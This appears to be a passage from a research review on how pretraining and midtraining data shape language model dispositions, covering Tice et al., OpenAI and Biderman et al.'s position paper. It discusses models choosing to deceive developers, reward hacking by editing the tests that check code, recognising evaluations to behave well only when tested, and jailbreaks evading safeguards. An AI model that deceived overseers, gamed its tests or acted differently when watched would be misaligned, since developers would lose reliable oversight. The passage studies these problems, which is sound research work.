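A base model asked to answer as an AI assistant is predicting what such a character would do. Tice and colleagues make this point about their test, which measures propensities rather than the ability to act on them. Their 6.9B models cannot handle long tasks or use tools, and even after post-training the ordinary model solves only 35% of a standard set of school mathematics problems. Such a model can choose "deceive the developers" from a list but could not keep up a deception over a long conversation.

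Small Pythia models can't be used to study reward hacking for a similar reason. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick only if the model sometimes finds it, and a weak model will seldom notice that it could edit the tests that check its code. Size can matter for midtraining too. Baines and colleagues midtrained a 4B model on up to 50 million tokens of documents and saw no effect on its behaviour at any amount. A null result in a small Pythia model would therefore be weak evidence about a large assistant.

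Awareness of being tested is even harder to study because it affects the measurements. OpenAI warns that documents about AI safety might teach a model to recognize tests and behave well in them without behaving better elsewhere, but its experiments did not check for this. Researchers could test it directly by pretraining two capable models, one with text about how people evaluate AI and one without. They would then give both models the same post-training and compare each model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in realistic use.

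Pretraining twin models with and without ordinary writing about AI would take a lot of compute. Each of the 6.9B runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and a model capable enough to be interesting would need far more. Midtraining a strong existing model takes much less, but it can't remove the effects of what the model read in pretraining. All three of OpenAI's models had already absorbed the same ordinary writing about AI, so comparing them cannot show how a capable model would behave if it had never read any. Data attribution could at least suggest which documents to remove first.

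### Whether to fix models after training

In the position paper, Biderman and colleagues criticize training a model on whatever text is available and correcting its behaviour afterwards. They compare this to film-makers planning to "fix it in post". They point out that safety training often fails when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data, puts a request in the past tense or writes in a language with little training text. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew chief executives as white men, the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts, which left the bias in the model.

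They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. The first is predicting a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it starts. The second is intervening when a run is heading toward an undesirable result, and the third is designing a training procedure that reliably produces chosen properties. They regard these abilities as signs of understanding, not proof, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

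In arguing for prediction, they mistakenly cite the 2023 memorization study's uncorrected finding that a model's own checkpoints are better predictors than smaller finished models.

Biderman and colleagues also answer the objection that engineering works well enough without theory. They say its successes are fragile, because a fix that works at one scale may not work at the next. Some safety researchers object that models are already in use, so safety work cannot wait for a science of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are necessary, but argue that recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) result directly from fixing models after training. They want research on training to supplement the fixes.

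The results on dangerous biology support changing the pretraining data, since filtering lasted much longer than the safeguards that others had added afterwards. The evidence is less favourable for dispositions. OpenAI's differences mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning, and in the ship experiments 2% of the later examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Evidently, the effects of pretraining can be fragile too. Li and colleagues got their lowest toxicity by choosing the pretraining data with the later treatment in mind, which suggests studying the two stages together. A developer who finds a fault shortly before release will still have to fix it without repeating pretraining, which would take months.
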